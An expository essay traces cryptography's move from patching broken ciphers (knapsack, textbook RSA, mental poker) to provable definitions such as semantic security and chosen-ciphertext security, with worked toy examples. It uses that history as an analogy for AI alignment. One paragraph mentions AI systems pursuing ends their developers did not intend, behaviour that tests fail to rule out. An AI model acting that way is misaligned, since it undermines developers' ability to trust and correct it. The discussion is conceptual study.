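# Cryptography's shift from patching attacks to provable security definitions, and what it implies for a formal theory of AI goals

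## How ciphers were judged before 1982

Cryptography is the study of how to communicate safely when someone hostile may be listening or interfering. Its oldest task is encryption, which hides the content of a message from everyone except the intended reader. For most of the subject's history, people considered a cipher good if nobody had broken it yet. Around 1982, a few computer scientists began to first define what an attacker may do and what would count as a successful attack, then build a scheme and try to prove that no attacker with realistic computing power could succeed against it. They changed their approach because the older way of working never reached an end.

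### Keys and adversaries

The sender encrypts a readable message, called the plaintext, into a ciphertext, and the receiver decrypts the ciphertext to recover the message. Both steps follow a general method controlled by a key, which is usually a number or a string of bits. In secret-key encryption the two parties share one key, which they must first exchange by a safe route such as a courier. Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in 1976, removes the need to share a secret key. Each user publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps secret a second key, the only one that can decrypt those messages.

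An adversary is any algorithm that tries to defeat a scheme within stated limits on computing power and access. Usually the algorithm must be efficient, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Trying every possible key is not efficient, because each extra bit of key doubles the number of keys to try.

The adversary is also assumed to know the method but not the secret key. Shannon called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe" in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the 1949 paper that gave cryptography a mathematical theory. He thought it realistic too, since a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. The assumption is plainly true of public-key encryption, because the encryption procedure is in a public directory.

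### Perfect secrecy and its price

Shannon was also the first to define exactly what it means for a cipher to hide a message completely. He represented the enemy's beliefs about the message before intercepting anything as a probability for each possible message. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext, whatever it is, leaves those probabilities unchanged. The ciphertext then carries no information about the message, so even unlimited computing power doesn't help the enemy.

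His smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two equally likely keys. Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and key B does the reverse. An eavesdropper who thought "yes" was 70% likely before seeing a 0 still thinks so afterward.

Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. For any ciphertext the enemy might see, every possible message must encrypt to it under some key, or the enemy could rule that message out. No single key can encrypt two messages to the same ciphertext, because the receiver could not tell them apart. There must therefore be at least as many keys as messages, so a message of a million bits needs a key of a million bits, which the parties cannot use again. Shannon thought this worthwhile for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or where there are few possible messages, but it is impractical for bulk traffic.

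With a shorter key, a long enough ciphertext usually has only one sensible reading, and the message is protected only by the work needed to find it. The number of keys is a poor guide to how much work that is. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, and Shannon estimated that a machine testing one every microsecond would need trillions of years. Yet people solve such ciphers with pencil and paper. By his estimate, just counting how often each letter appears in a 200-letter ciphertext cuts the number of candidate keys by a factor of about 10¹².

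Shannon rightly argued that resisting the standard methods of attack was not enough, writing that "we must be sure that no method whatever will break the system easily". He suggested two ways to do this. A designer could describe the possible attacks in terms general enough to cover them all, or build the cipher so that breaking it requires solving some problem already known to be laborious. But he conceded that it was hard to make these ideas precise enough for theorems, and for three decades designers mostly worked without them.

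### Propose, break, revise

*Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (Rogaway, 2012) describes the "classical" approach, in which cryptographers find a problem, devise a scheme for it, wait to see whether interesting attacks turn up, and revise the scheme when they do. Block's lecture slides for *CS 594* (2026) shorten this to construct, break, patch, repeat. According to *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004), the only ground for confidence in a scheme was that smart people had failed to find an attack. Rogaway warns in a footnote that this greatly simplifies the history. Some proofs about the difficulty of breaking ciphers existed before 1982, including one discussed below.

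The Merkle–Hellman knapsack system, one of the first public-key schemes, went through the cycle in about six years. In his thesis, Ralph Merkle dated the work to the summer of 1976, and he and Hellman published the system in 1978. It is based on the puzzle of finding which weights in a list add up to a given total. *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, a survey by Odlyzko, reports that the best method then known for a general list of n weights took on the order of 2 to the power n/2 steps. The puzzle is easy if each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, as in 2, 3, 7, 14, because one can work down from the largest and take each weight that fits in the remaining total.

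The receiver begins with an easy list like this one and disguises it. Suppose she multiplies each weight by 12, keeps the remainder on division by 29, and publishes the resulting list, 24, 7, 26, 23. In the full scheme she also shuffles the order. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the sender adds the first, third and fourth public weights and transmits 73. The receiver multiplies 73 by 17 and again keeps the remainder on division by 29, which is 23. This undoes the disguise because 12 × 17 leaves remainder 1 on division by 29. Since 23 is 14 + 7 + 2, she can read off the bits. An eavesdropper faces what looks like the general puzzle.

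People had doubts about the scheme early on. Anyone can see that the ciphertext, 73, is odd and that only two of the public weights, 7 and 23, are odd, so the message must use exactly one of them. Every ciphertext leaked one such bit. Odlyzko reports that people found this suspicious, though nobody ever found a way to exploit it. In December 1978, Shamir and Zippel broke a simplified version of the scheme in *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme*. They judged that the full version seemed to resist their attack and suggested ways to strengthen it.

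Then in the spring of 1982 Adi Shamir broke the basic system itself. The disguise leaves numerical relations among the public weights that random numbers would almost never satisfy, and Shamir saw that an existing algorithm could find those relations efficiently. Any multiplier and divisor that turn the public list back into an easy one will work, so the attacker does not need to find the receiver's own pair. Lagarias later showed that a variant of the attack breaks a share of such systems that approaches one as the list grows.

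In May 1982, a Usenet contributor, dhp, reported in *Knapsack Code Broken* that variations of the code still seemed secure, but that some cryptographers wondered whether these would be broken next. Ernest Brickell later broke the version that repeats the disguise several times. Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest responded with a new design in *A Knapsack Type Public Key Cryptosystem* (1985), continuing the cycle of attack and redesign.

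*Scientific American* reported that Shamir had found a fast solution to the knapsack problem. Lenstra corrected this in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*. The general problem was as hard after April 1982 as before. People had wrongly inferred, by analogy and without proof, that the cipher was secure because the problem was hard.

### What textbook RSA gives away

RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, was not broken in this way, but it shows that an unbroken cipher can still leak a good deal of information. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published it in February 1978 in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. The receiver picks two large secret primes p and q and publishes their product n together with an exponent e. She keeps a second exponent d secret, chosen so that e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To encrypt a message m, a number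 below n, the sender raises it to the power e, divides by n and keeps the remainder. The receiver recovers m by doing the same to the ciphertext with d in place of e.

Rivest and colleagues recommended primes of 100 digits. A toy version has p = 3 and q = 11, so n = 33, with e = 3 and d = 7 (3 × 7 = 21, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 20). The message 2 encrypts to 2³ = 8. To decrypt, the receiver computes 8⁷, which leaves remainder 2 on division by 33. Cryptographers call this bare form "textbook" RSA. It leaks at least three things to an adversary who can neither factor n nor find d.

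The message 2 encrypts to 8 every time, so an eavesdropper who suspects that the message is 2 can encrypt 2 with the public key and compare the result with the ciphertext. Rivest and colleagues knew that anyone could in principle decrypt by testing every message, but said there would be far too many to test. That is true if the message could be any 200-digit number, but not if it is "yes" or "no", or somebody's salary.

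Multiplying two ciphertexts also gives the encryption of the product of their messages. The encryption of 2 is 8, and 8 times 8 is 64, which leaves remainder 31 on division by 33, or 31 mod 33 for short. That is the encryption of 4, the product of 2 and 2. Suppose that a rival in a sealed auction bids 7 and sends the ciphertext 13. A competitor who cannot read it can still multiply it by 8 and submit the result, 5 mod 33, which decrypts to 14, twice the rival's bid.

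The last leak is the message's Jacobi symbol. For a prime p and a number that p does not divide, the symbol is +1 if the number is a square mod p and −1 if it is not. For n = pq, it is the product of the symbols for p and q. The symbol of a product is the product of the symbols, and the exponent e is always odd, so encryption leaves the symbol unchanged. For example, 5 has symbol −1 for the prime 3 and +1 for the prime 11 (since 4 × 4 = 16 = 5 mod 11), so its symbol for 33 is −1. It encrypts to 26, which also has symbol −1. The definition uses the secret primes, but Goldwasser and Micali (1982) pointed out in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* that the symbol can be computed without them. Rivest and colleagues had already published a suitable procedure in the RSA paper, where they used it to test whether numbers are prime.

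### Why a list of leaks stays open

A designer could try to patch all three, but each patch would fix only a problem that somebody happened to notice, and the next one might be of any kind. Goldwasser and Micali argued that when encryption is a fixed public function, whether a message encrypts to an even number is a fact about the message, and anyone holding the ciphertext can check it. In the toy example, 2 and 5 encrypt to even numbers and 4 does not. Anything else that can be computed from a ciphertext is also a fact about the message. Most of these facts look useless, but whether they are depends on what the messages mean, which the designer of a general-purpose cipher cannot know.

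So the list is never finished. Ten years without an addition is some evidence about the cipher, but stronger evidence about who was looking and what they thought to try. The list can also mislead, as the knapsack leak shows. People had known about the odd-or-even bit for years, but the break came from somewhere else.

A proof that decryption is hard did not show that a cipher was secure either. Michael Rabin had proposed a variant of RSA that squares the message, and he proved that anyone who could find a square root for even 1% of the possible ciphertexts could factor n. This was a much stronger result than Merkle and Hellman had. Goldwasser and Micali objected that it concerns numbers spread over the whole range below n, whereas English sentences written as numbers are a tiny part of that range. A method that could read only English sentences would hardly ever work on the random numbers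 used in Rabin's proof, so it would not help anyone to factor n. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an adversary can read the messages people actually send, or learn partial information about them.

### Poker over the telephone

Partial information mattered most in mental poker. Robert Floyd had asked whether two people who do not trust each other could play fair poker over the telephone. In *Mental Poker*, Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979) proved that this is impossible and also gave a protocol for doing it. They left readers to work out why both results were right, which is that the proof allows the players unlimited computing power and the protocol assumes their power is limited. In their abstract, they promised a "correct & complete protocol".

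Rabin illustrated the protocol with padlocked boxes. Bob puts each of the 52 cards in its own box, locks every box with his padlock, shuffles them and sends them to Alice. She returns five, which Bob opens as his hand. She then picks five for herself, adds her own padlock to each and sends them to Bob, who removes his padlocks and returns the boxes for her to open. In the numerical version, locking a card means raising its number to a secret odd power modulo a large prime that both players know, and the locks can be removed in either order.

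Richard Lipton saw the problem as soon as he got the paper, he recalls in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010). Raising a number to an odd power modulo a prime doesn't change whether it is a square. Modulo 11, for instance, the squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. With the secret exponent 3, card 4 becomes 9, another square, while card 2 becomes 8, which is not one. Checking whether a number is a square modulo a prime is quick, so a player could sort the encrypted cards into two groups without knowing the exponent. *Poker Protocols* (Fortune and Merritt, 1985) puts the leak at about one bit per card, and according to Lipton it let the dealer control who got the aces.

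Rivest promptly mailed back a fix. It stopped the dealer from controlling where the aces went, but the other player could still learn a few bits of information about the dealer's hand, which Lipton considered enough to win in the long run. Fortune and Merritt report that Lipton also discussed numbering the cards so that all of them are squares, but noted that this still gave no guarantee of security. Coppersmith's *Cheating at Mental Poker* later described two more ways to cheat a careless implementation, one of which works when the prime is badly chosen.

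Shamir and colleagues required their cipher to have five properties. Two concern security: nobody can work out the key from a card and its encryption, and nobody can find two keys that make two different cards look the same when encrypted. Lipton's attack violates neither. The informal rules of the game required that a player have no information about the other's cards, but none of the five properties expressed that requirement.

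Goldwasser and Micali later told Lipton how much his paper on cheating had influenced them. They responded by replacing the list of leaks with one definition that covered everything an adversary could efficiently learn about a message. But a formal definition can fail to capture security. In 1976 Lipton heard Gerry Popek present a formula meant to define the security of an operating system. Popek's team hoped to prove within two years that their code satisfied it. Lipton showed on the blackboard that every function satisfies the formula, so a proof would have established nothing about the system.

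AI developers face a similar problem with misalignment, in which a system pursues ends they did not intend. Testers find a bad behaviour and developers train it away, but they cannot tell from the tests a system has passed what else it might do. Does the way cryptography escaped its own cycle of attacks and patches show how to reason about misaligned systems? If so, does it support a single formal theory of goals or a separate definition for each kind of failure?

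## Semantic security: one definition in place of a list of leaks

In 1982 Goldwasser and Micali proposed judging a cipher by comparing two adversaries, one that has the ciphertext and one that does not. The cipher is secure if anything the first can work out about the message, the second can work out almost as well. This definition covers all information about the message, so nobody has to list the possible leaks in advance.

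They likened the older public-key schemes to a handkerchief over a woman's face. It hides her identity from strangers but not from her mother, and even a stranger can see her height and the colour of her hair. Similarly, those schemes might fail to hide certain special messages, and might reveal part of any message.

### Guessing with and without the ciphertext

Goldwasser and Micali's first version covered yes-or-no properties of the message that are easy to compute, such as whether an odd number of its bits are 1. Suppose the property holds with probability p, where p is at least one half. An adversary that ignores the ciphertext and always answers "yes" is right with probability p. An adversary has what they called an ε advantage if it is right with probability greater than p + ε. A scheme is secure if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible advantage.

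Two years later, *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) extended this to any function f of the message, including functions that no computer could evaluate, and named the result semantic security. The paper explained the definition with three guessing games. In the first, someone draws a message m at random and the adversary has to guess f(m) without seeing anything. The adversary knows how likely each message is, so its best strategy is to name the most likely value of f(m). In the second game, it also receives an encryption of m. In the third, it receives the encryption and also chooses f, after studying the public encryption algorithm. A scheme is semantically secure if no efficient adversary can win the third game noticeably more often than the first.

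Suppose the message is one of 52 playing cards, all equally likely. A blind guess at the suit is right a quarter of the time. The best blind guess at whether the card is an ace is "no", which is right 12 times in 13. Semantic security requires that seeing the ciphertext barely improve the chance of guessing correctly on these or any other questions about the card. With Lipton's attack on mental poker, a player could answer one such question with certainty.

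Semantic security is Shannon's perfect secrecy, except that the adversary must be efficient. This restriction removes the need for a key as long as the message.

Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, gives the definition in its modern form. For every efficient algorithm A that receives the ciphertext, there must be an efficient algorithm B that does not, such that

Pr[A(e, c, h(m)) = f(m)] < Pr[B(h(m)) = f(m)] + μ(n)

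Here m is the message, c is its encryption under the public key e, f(m) is what the adversary wants to find out, and h(m) is anything the adversary already knew about the message, such as the first line of the letter. The number n sets the key size and, for simplicity, is also the message length. Both algorithms receive n as input, because this kind of encryption is not meant to hide how long a message is.

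The last term, μ(n), is negligible, which means that for any fixed power k, it is smaller than 1/nᵏ once n is large enough. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible but 1/n³ is not. When n is 100, the first is about one in 10³⁰ and the second is one in a million. Cryptographers use this definition because an adversary can repeat an attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/n³, an efficient algorithm has time to make n³ attempts, and at least one will probably succeed. But it doesn't have time to make enough attempts for success to become likely when the probability of each is negligible.

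The definition also allows the adversary more running time than the honest users. The honest users' algorithms must run within a fixed power of n, preferably a small one, while the adversary's may use any power of n.

### The indistinguishability game

Semantic security is awkward to prove for a particular scheme, because the proof has to deal with every f and every way the messages might be distributed. Lipton and Regan (2013), in *Psst—It's The Definition*, describe how a second definition from the 1984 paper gets rid of these loose quantities. Cryptographers now usually state it as a security game, an imagined contest between the adversary and the scheme:

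1. The scheme generates a public key and a secret key, and the adversary receives the public one.
2. The adversary picks two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁.
3. A referee tosses a fair coin, encrypts m₀ if it lands heads and m₁ if it lands tails, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The adversary answers which of the two messages it was.

The adversary's advantage is the distance between its success rate and that of a coin toss:

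Advantage = | Pr[the answer is right] − ½ |

A scheme has indistinguishable encryptions if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. An adversary that guesses has advantage 0, and one that is always right has advantage ½. So does one that is always wrong, since anyone could reverse its answers. (Goldreich instead takes the probability that the adversary answers "m₁" when that is correct and subtracts the probability that it does so when the message was m₀. The result is exactly twice as large.)

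The adversary in this game holds the public key, so it can encrypt as many messages of its own as it likes. Cryptographers call this a chosen-plaintext attack, and nobody can prevent it in public-key encryption. The game also lets the adversary choose m₀ and m₁, although few real eavesdroppers can even narrow a message down to two candidates.

Goldwasser and Micali divided the adversary's work between two algorithms, a "message-finder" that looks for a promising pair of messages and a "line-tapper" that tries to tell their encryptions apart. Their definition allows pairs whose encryptions can be told apart, provided no efficient algorithm can find such a pair. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, pointed out that this matters when the message is the secret key itself. Goldwasser and Micali's security proof no longer works if a user encrypts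 her own secret key, which designers of larger protocols would sometimes like to do.

### Why the two definitions agree

Suppose an adversary can win the game with some pair m₀ and m₁. Suppose also that a sender sends only those two messages, equally often, and let f indicate which one she sent. A guess made without the ciphertext is right half the time and the adversary is right more often, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

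To prove the converse, suppose the scheme passes the game, and let A be any algorithm that tries to learn f(m) from the ciphertext. Goldreich builds the required algorithm B, which never sees that ciphertext. B makes its own pair of keys, encrypts a meaningless message such as a row of 1s, and runs A on the result. If A did noticeably worse on the meaningless message than on the real one, someone could use that difference to tell the two encryptions apart and win the game. So A must do about as well on the meaningless message, which means B does about as well as A does with the real ciphertext.

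Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, worked out how much advantage is lost in passing from one definition to the other. Let p be the success rate of the best blind guess at f(m), and suppose A manages p + δ with the ciphertext. To play the game, draw two messages at random and independently, submit them, and run A on the ciphertext that comes back. If A's output fits only one of the two messages, name that one, and otherwise toss a coin. The output fits the encrypted message with probability p + δ. It fits the other with probability at most p, because A has received nothing that depends on it. The answer is therefore right with probability at least

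½ + ½((p + δ) − p) = ½ + δ/2

An edge of one in a thousand at guessing f(m) thus becomes an advantage of one in two thousand in the game. The original proof would have reduced it to about one in a million. But this strategy requires checking whether A's output fits a message, so Dodis and Ruhl limited semantic security to facts that someone can check efficiently. They argued that an adversary gains little from a guess it can't verify. That is debatable, since people often profit from acting on unverified guesses, and Goldreich's version omits the restriction.

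### Why encryption has to be random

An adversary can easily win the game against textbook RSA by encrypting both of its messages itself and checking which result matches the ciphertext. The same strategy works against every public-key scheme that always encrypts a given message to the same ciphertext. A secure scheme must therefore have many possible ciphertexts for each message, and the sender must choose among them at random.

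An adversary who can read some fact about a message from its ciphertext can use this in the game by submitting two messages that differ in that fact. In the toy RSA scheme with n = 33, the adversary could submit 4 and 5, whose Jacobi symbols are +1 and −1, and compute the symbol of the ciphertext to tell which one was encrypted. If a scheme is proven to pass the game, no efficient strategy works against it, including those nobody has thought of yet.

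The definition also covers anything an eavesdropper might learn by multiplying ciphertexts, such as that one message is the product of two others. (In public-key encryption, a scheme that is secure for one message is also secure for many.) The definition does not cover the competitor who doubled a rival's sealed bid, because he learned nothing about the bid.

Hiding a message in a random number does not guarantee secrecy, because a function that is hard to invert can still reveal part of its input. Goldwasser and Micali considered a sender who places a one-bit message at an agreed position in an otherwise random number x, then encrypts x with such a function. For a large prime p and a suitable base g, nobody knew an efficient way to recover x from gˣ mod p, but anyone can tell whether x is even, because gˣ is a square mod p exactly when it is. With p = 11 and g = 2, for example, the even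 powers give 4, 5, 9, 3 and 1, which are all the nonzero squares mod 11.

Donald Johnson suggested putting the bit at a random position in x and recording that position in the first seven bits. But a function might still reveal those seven bits and the bit they point to. Goldwasser and Micali needed a problem with a single-bit answer that was hard to predict even slightly better than by guessing.

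### Sending a bit as a square or a non-square

They found one in the squares modulo a composite number. The receiver picks two secret primes and publishes their product N, together with a number that is not a square mod N but has Jacobi symbol +1. *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2002) uses primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, because N − 1 is then always such a number. For example, the primes 7 and 11 give a toy public key of N = 77 and the non-square 76.

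To send a bit, the sender picks a random r that shares no factor with 77. She transmits r² mod 77 for a 0 and 76r² mod 77 for a 1. With r = 2, a 0 becomes 4 and a 1 becomes 73, the remainder when 76 × 4 = 304 is divided by 77.

The receiver has to decide whether the number she gets is a square mod 77. This is true exactly when the number is a square both mod 7 and mod 11. The squares mod 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and the squares mod 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9.

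| Ciphertext | Mod 7 | Mod 11 | Square mod 77? | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, a square | 4, a square | Yes | 0 |
| 73 | 3, not a square | 7, not a square | No | 1 |

With large primes she can't list the squares, but she can quickly test whether a number is a square by raising it to the power (p − 1)/2 and checking whether the remainder mod p is 1. For p = 7 the power is 3. The first ciphertext gives 4³ = 64, which leaves 1, and the second gives 3³ = 27, which leaves 6.

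The sender encrypts a longer message one bit at a time, with a new r for each bit. With r equal to 2, 3 and 5, the message 101 becomes 73, 9, 52, so the two 1s have different encryptions. A 0 and a 1 each have 15 possible encryptions mod 77. All 30 have Jacobi symbol +1, so an eavesdropper can no longer learn anything from the symbol.

She could factor 77, but if she can't factor N, she needs another way to decide whether a number with symbol +1 is a square. Gauss discussed this problem in 1801, and in 2002 Goldwasser knew of no way to solve it without first factoring N. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that no efficient algorithm can solve it for more than a negligible share of the N that are products of two large primes of equal length. This is a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem.

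### From an eavesdropper to a solver

Goldwasser and Micali proved that their scheme is secure if this assumption is true. The proof is a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attack on the scheme into a solution of the hard problem. It has two main steps.

Suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of 000 from encryptions of 111. It answers "111" for 20% of the former and 50% of the latter. Run it also on encryptions of the messages in between, changing one bit at a time, and suppose the rates are as follows:

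| Message encrypted | 000 | 100 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary answers "111" | 20% | 22% | 45% | 50% |

The rate climbs 30 points in three steps, so at least one step must account for 10 points or more. Here it is the step from 100 to 110, which differ only in the middle bit. That difference can be used to guess whether a number z with symbol +1 is a square. The guesser encrypts a 1, puts z after it, adds an encryption of 0, and gives all three to the adversary. If z is a square, they are an encryption of 100, and if not, of 110. The guesser says "not a square" if the adversary answers "111" and "square" otherwise. If z is as likely to be a square as not, this guess is right 61.5% of the time. Longer messages need more steps, and the guesser's edge is smaller, but it does not become negligible. This is called the hybrid argument, and cryptographers use it throughout the field.

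A method that is right 61.5% of the time on average might still always fail for certain numbers. The second step solves this by multiplying z by random squares. Each product is a random square if z is a square and a random non-square if it is not, so one question about z becomes any number of questions about random numbers, all with the same answer. In the example, the method labels 78% of squares and 55% of non-squares as squares, and a few hundred products are enough to show which rate applies. If the rates were 51% and 49%, it would take tens of thousands, which is still efficient. So for any given N, the problem is either hard on average or easy for every number. Goldwasser and Micali also proved that publishing a randomly chosen non-square as part of the key does not make the problem easier.

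The scheme also avoids the objection that Rabin's proof covered random numbers but not English sentences. It encrypts a sentence as a sequence of random squares and random non-squares, which are exactly the numbers the assumption covers.

Goldreich explains why cryptographers shouldn't just assume that a scheme is secure, even though the proof needs an assumption anyway. Until someone builds a scheme from something better understood, nobody knows whether the definition can be met at all. A simple assumption that many people have studied is also better than a new one about a complicated scheme. But he concedes that the only justification for such assumptions is the combined belief of hundreds or thousands of researchers. Trust in them comes from failed attacks, as trust in ciphers did before 1982, but mathematicians can now concentrate on a few plainly stated problems instead of starting again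 with each new cipher.

The assumptions behind security proofs sometimes fail. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but urged everyone to move faster to newer standards that rest on different mathematics. When an assumption fails, the schemes that depend on it lose their proofs, but the definition of security stays the same, and replacement schemes can be designed to meet it.

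The scheme produces very long ciphertexts because it encrypts each bit of the message as a number as long as N. With an N of 2,048 bits, a text of 1,000 characters grows from 8,000 bits to about 16 million, or two megabytes. The definition does not require this much expansion. Manuel Blum and Goldwasser soon found another scheme that meets it, with a ciphertext longer than the message by only one number about the size of N.

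### A third definition, from data compression

In 1982 Andrew Yao proposed another definition of security, drawn from information theory. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a batch of messages in as few bits as possible. Both have encryptions of the messages, but Bob can't decrypt them. If having the encryptions reduces the number of bits Alice needs to send, they contain usable information. A scheme is secure in Yao's sense if the encryptions save at most a negligible number of bits.

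Silvio Micali, Charles Rackoff and Robert Sloan proved that this definition is equivalent to the other two. Sloan credits Rackoff with one step, which shows that a scheme that fails the indistinguishability game also fails Yao's test. Suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of two messages apart slightly better than by chance. Call the messages 0 and 1, and suppose Alice's batch is a random sequence of them, such as 1001. She would need four bits to send it to Bob without the encryptions, but with them she sends only three, which tell him whether each message differs from the next: yes, no, yes. Bob then knows that the batch is either 1001 or 0110. He runs the adversary on each encryption and picks the sequence that matches more of its answers. If the batch is long enough, even a slight edge makes him almost certain to be right, so Alice saves one bit.

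Sloan presented the equivalence as evidence that cryptographers had found the right formalization of security. It is good evidence, because a definition that depended on an accident of wording would be unlikely to match one about compression. But all three definitions concern an eavesdropper who only listens and computes. Their agreement suggests that they capture what it means to reveal nothing to such an eavesdropper, but it doesn't imply that other attackers matter less.

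The definitions did not match as first published. Goldwasser and Micali had given the key-generation algorithm the probability of each message. Sloan altered a secure scheme so that, when all n-bit messages were equally likely, it sent the message of all 0s and the message of all 1s unencrypted. An adversary easily wins the game by submitting those two messages. But the altered scheme is semantically secure in the original sense, because the two messages are so rare that they barely help an adversary guess at random messages. Sloan's remedy was to withhold these probabilities from the key generator, so that a scheme has to be secure for every distribution, including one in which those two are the only messages. He called the faults minor technical choices, but they had gone uncorrected in the published definitions, and Dodis and Ruhl adjusted semantic security again in 1999.

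### All strategies, one kind of failure

Semantic security covers every strategy available to an adversary with limited computing power, every distribution of messages, and every fact about those messages. Goldreich argues that the definition can't assume a particular strategy, because the adversary acts after the designer has finished and will look for something the designer did not foresee. The only assumption he considers justified is the limit on computing power.

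Under the definition of semantic security, the only thing that matters about an adversary is its success rate. The definition applies equally to a thief, a rival firm and a bored student, and to attacks based on deep number theory and attacks found by accident. The proof can ignore these differences because the reduction uses the adversary only by running it, giving it inputs and recording its answers. This works regardless of how the adversary finds its answers or what its purpose is.

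The definition covers only one kind of failure, in which an eavesdropper learns something about a message from its ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali could write it only because they had settled on that failure. They knew there were others, having already shown with Po Tong that a legitimate user of a public-key system could break its security by exchanging messages with other users.

Their scheme also permits a version of the sealed-bid trick. Someone who intercepts the ciphertext 73 can multiply it by the public number 76 and pass on the result, 4 mod 77. The receiver then decrypts a 0 where the sender wrote a 1. The interceptor has flipped the bit without learning it, and the scheme is still semantically secure.

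## Chosen-ciphertext security: strengthening the definition

An attacker can flip an encrypted bit in Goldwasser and Micali's scheme without learning its value. He can also learn its value if the receiver will decrypt a different ciphertext for him. Suppose he intercepts 73, the encryption of an unknown bit under the toy key N = 77. He multiplies it by 9, which is 3² and therefore an encryption of 0, and gets 657, or 41 mod 77. Multiplying by a square doesn't change whether a number is a square mod 77, so 41 encrypts the same bit as 73. If he picked the square at random, the receiver can't connect the two ciphertexts. She decrypts 41 and tells him the answer is 1, so he knows that 73 also encrypts 1.

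This doesn't contradict the security proof, because the adversary in the indistinguishability game never gets anything decrypted. A similar request does even more damage to Rabin's variant of RSA, in which the sender squares the message. The receiver decrypts by finding a square root, and the proof that made Rabin's scheme look safer than RSA shows how to use square roots to factor n, which reveals the secret key. With n = 77, the attacker squares 2 and sends her 4, which has the square roots 2, 9, 68 and 75. If she replies with 9, he subtracts 2 and gets 7, a factor of 77. If she replies with 2 or 75, he tries another number.

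### Giving the adversary a decryption oracle

Cryptographers model this kind of help as an oracle, a box that answers one type of question without showing how. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the adversary plays the same indistinguishability game but can also send ciphertexts to an oracle that decrypts them.

Moni Naor and Moti Yung defined a version in 1990 in which the adversary loses the oracle as soon as it receives the target ciphertext. People call this a lunchtime attack, as if someone had used the decryption machine while its owner was out. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the adversary keep the oracle afterwards, provided it never submitted the target. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, call the two versions non-adaptive and adaptive. The attack on Rabin's scheme is non-adaptive because it needs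 no target. The attack on 73 is adaptive because the attacker must see 73 before computing 41.

Bellare and colleagues concede that it looks artificial to forbid the adversary only from asking the oracle to decrypt the target ciphertext, since an adversary with the oracle could surely submit that ciphertext, and one without it couldn't submit anything. They reply that much the same situation arises when two parties use encryption to agree on a key for a conversation. They also warn against taking the game too literally. A scheme that passes it is safe to use in larger protocols whose details its designer can't foresee. Rogaway makes a similar point about basic components in general, preferring a simple, pessimistic definition to a more faithful but complicated one.

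The stronger games make proofs harder because the reduction has to answer the adversary's decryption requests, apparently without the secret key. Naor and Yung solved this by having the sender encrypt the message twice, under two public keys, and attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that both ciphertexts contain the same message and reveals nothing else. Either secret key is enough to decrypt, so the reduction can keep one to answer requests while it uses the adversary to attack encryption under the other key. Naor and Yung proved this scheme secure against lunchtime attacks. In 1991, Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor presented one that also resists adaptive attacks. Both schemes were far too slow for everyday use.

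### Non-malleability

Dolev, Dwork and Naor were also the first to define security against the attack in the sealed-bid auction, where a competitor doubles a rival's encrypted bid without learning it. They called an encryption scheme non-malleable if nobody can turn a ciphertext into a different one that encrypts a related message.

Bellare and colleagues state this as a game. The adversary studies the public key and names a set of possible messages, with a probability for each. The referee draws a message x and hands over its encryption. The adversary answers with a new ciphertext, which decrypts to some message x′, and a relation R that it hopes will hold between x and x′, such as "x′ is twice x". (It may also submit several ciphertexts at once.) Some relations hold often by luck, so the referee draws a second message x̃ in the same way, which the adversary never sees in any form, and checks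 how often R holds for that one:

Advantage = | Pr[R(x, x′)] − Pr[R(x̃, x′)] |

In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, let the message x be a random bit and let R be "the two bits differ". Multiplying the ciphertext by the public non-square always flips the bit, so R always holds between x and the new plaintext, whereas it would hold between x and an unrelated random bit only half the time. The adversary's advantage is therefore ½, so the scheme is malleable. Sending back the original ciphertext does not count as a success, because no encryption scheme can prevent it. An auctioneer who wants to prevent copied bids has to do so another way, for instance by refusing any ciphertext she has already received.

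### Which notions imply which

By the mid-1990s cryptographers had two goals for the adversary and three levels of access to decryption, and it wasn't obvious how the combinations compared. Bellare and colleagues worked out the relation between every pair. The table uses their abbreviations: IND for indistinguishability, NM for non-malleability, CPA for chosen-plaintext attack and CCA for chosen-ciphertext attack.

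| When the adversary can have ciphertexts decrypted | It learns nothing about the message | It cannot make a related ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| Never | IND-CPA | NM-CPA |
| Only before it sees the target | IND-CCA1 | NM-CCA1 |
| Before and after | IND-CCA2 | NM-CCA2 |

A scheme that meets one of these notions also meets those above it in the same column, because an adversary can ignore its oracle. A scheme that meets a notion on the right also meets the one to its left. To see why, suppose an adversary can tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains. It can then reverse every bit of that message and encrypt the result, producing a new ciphertext that contains a related message.

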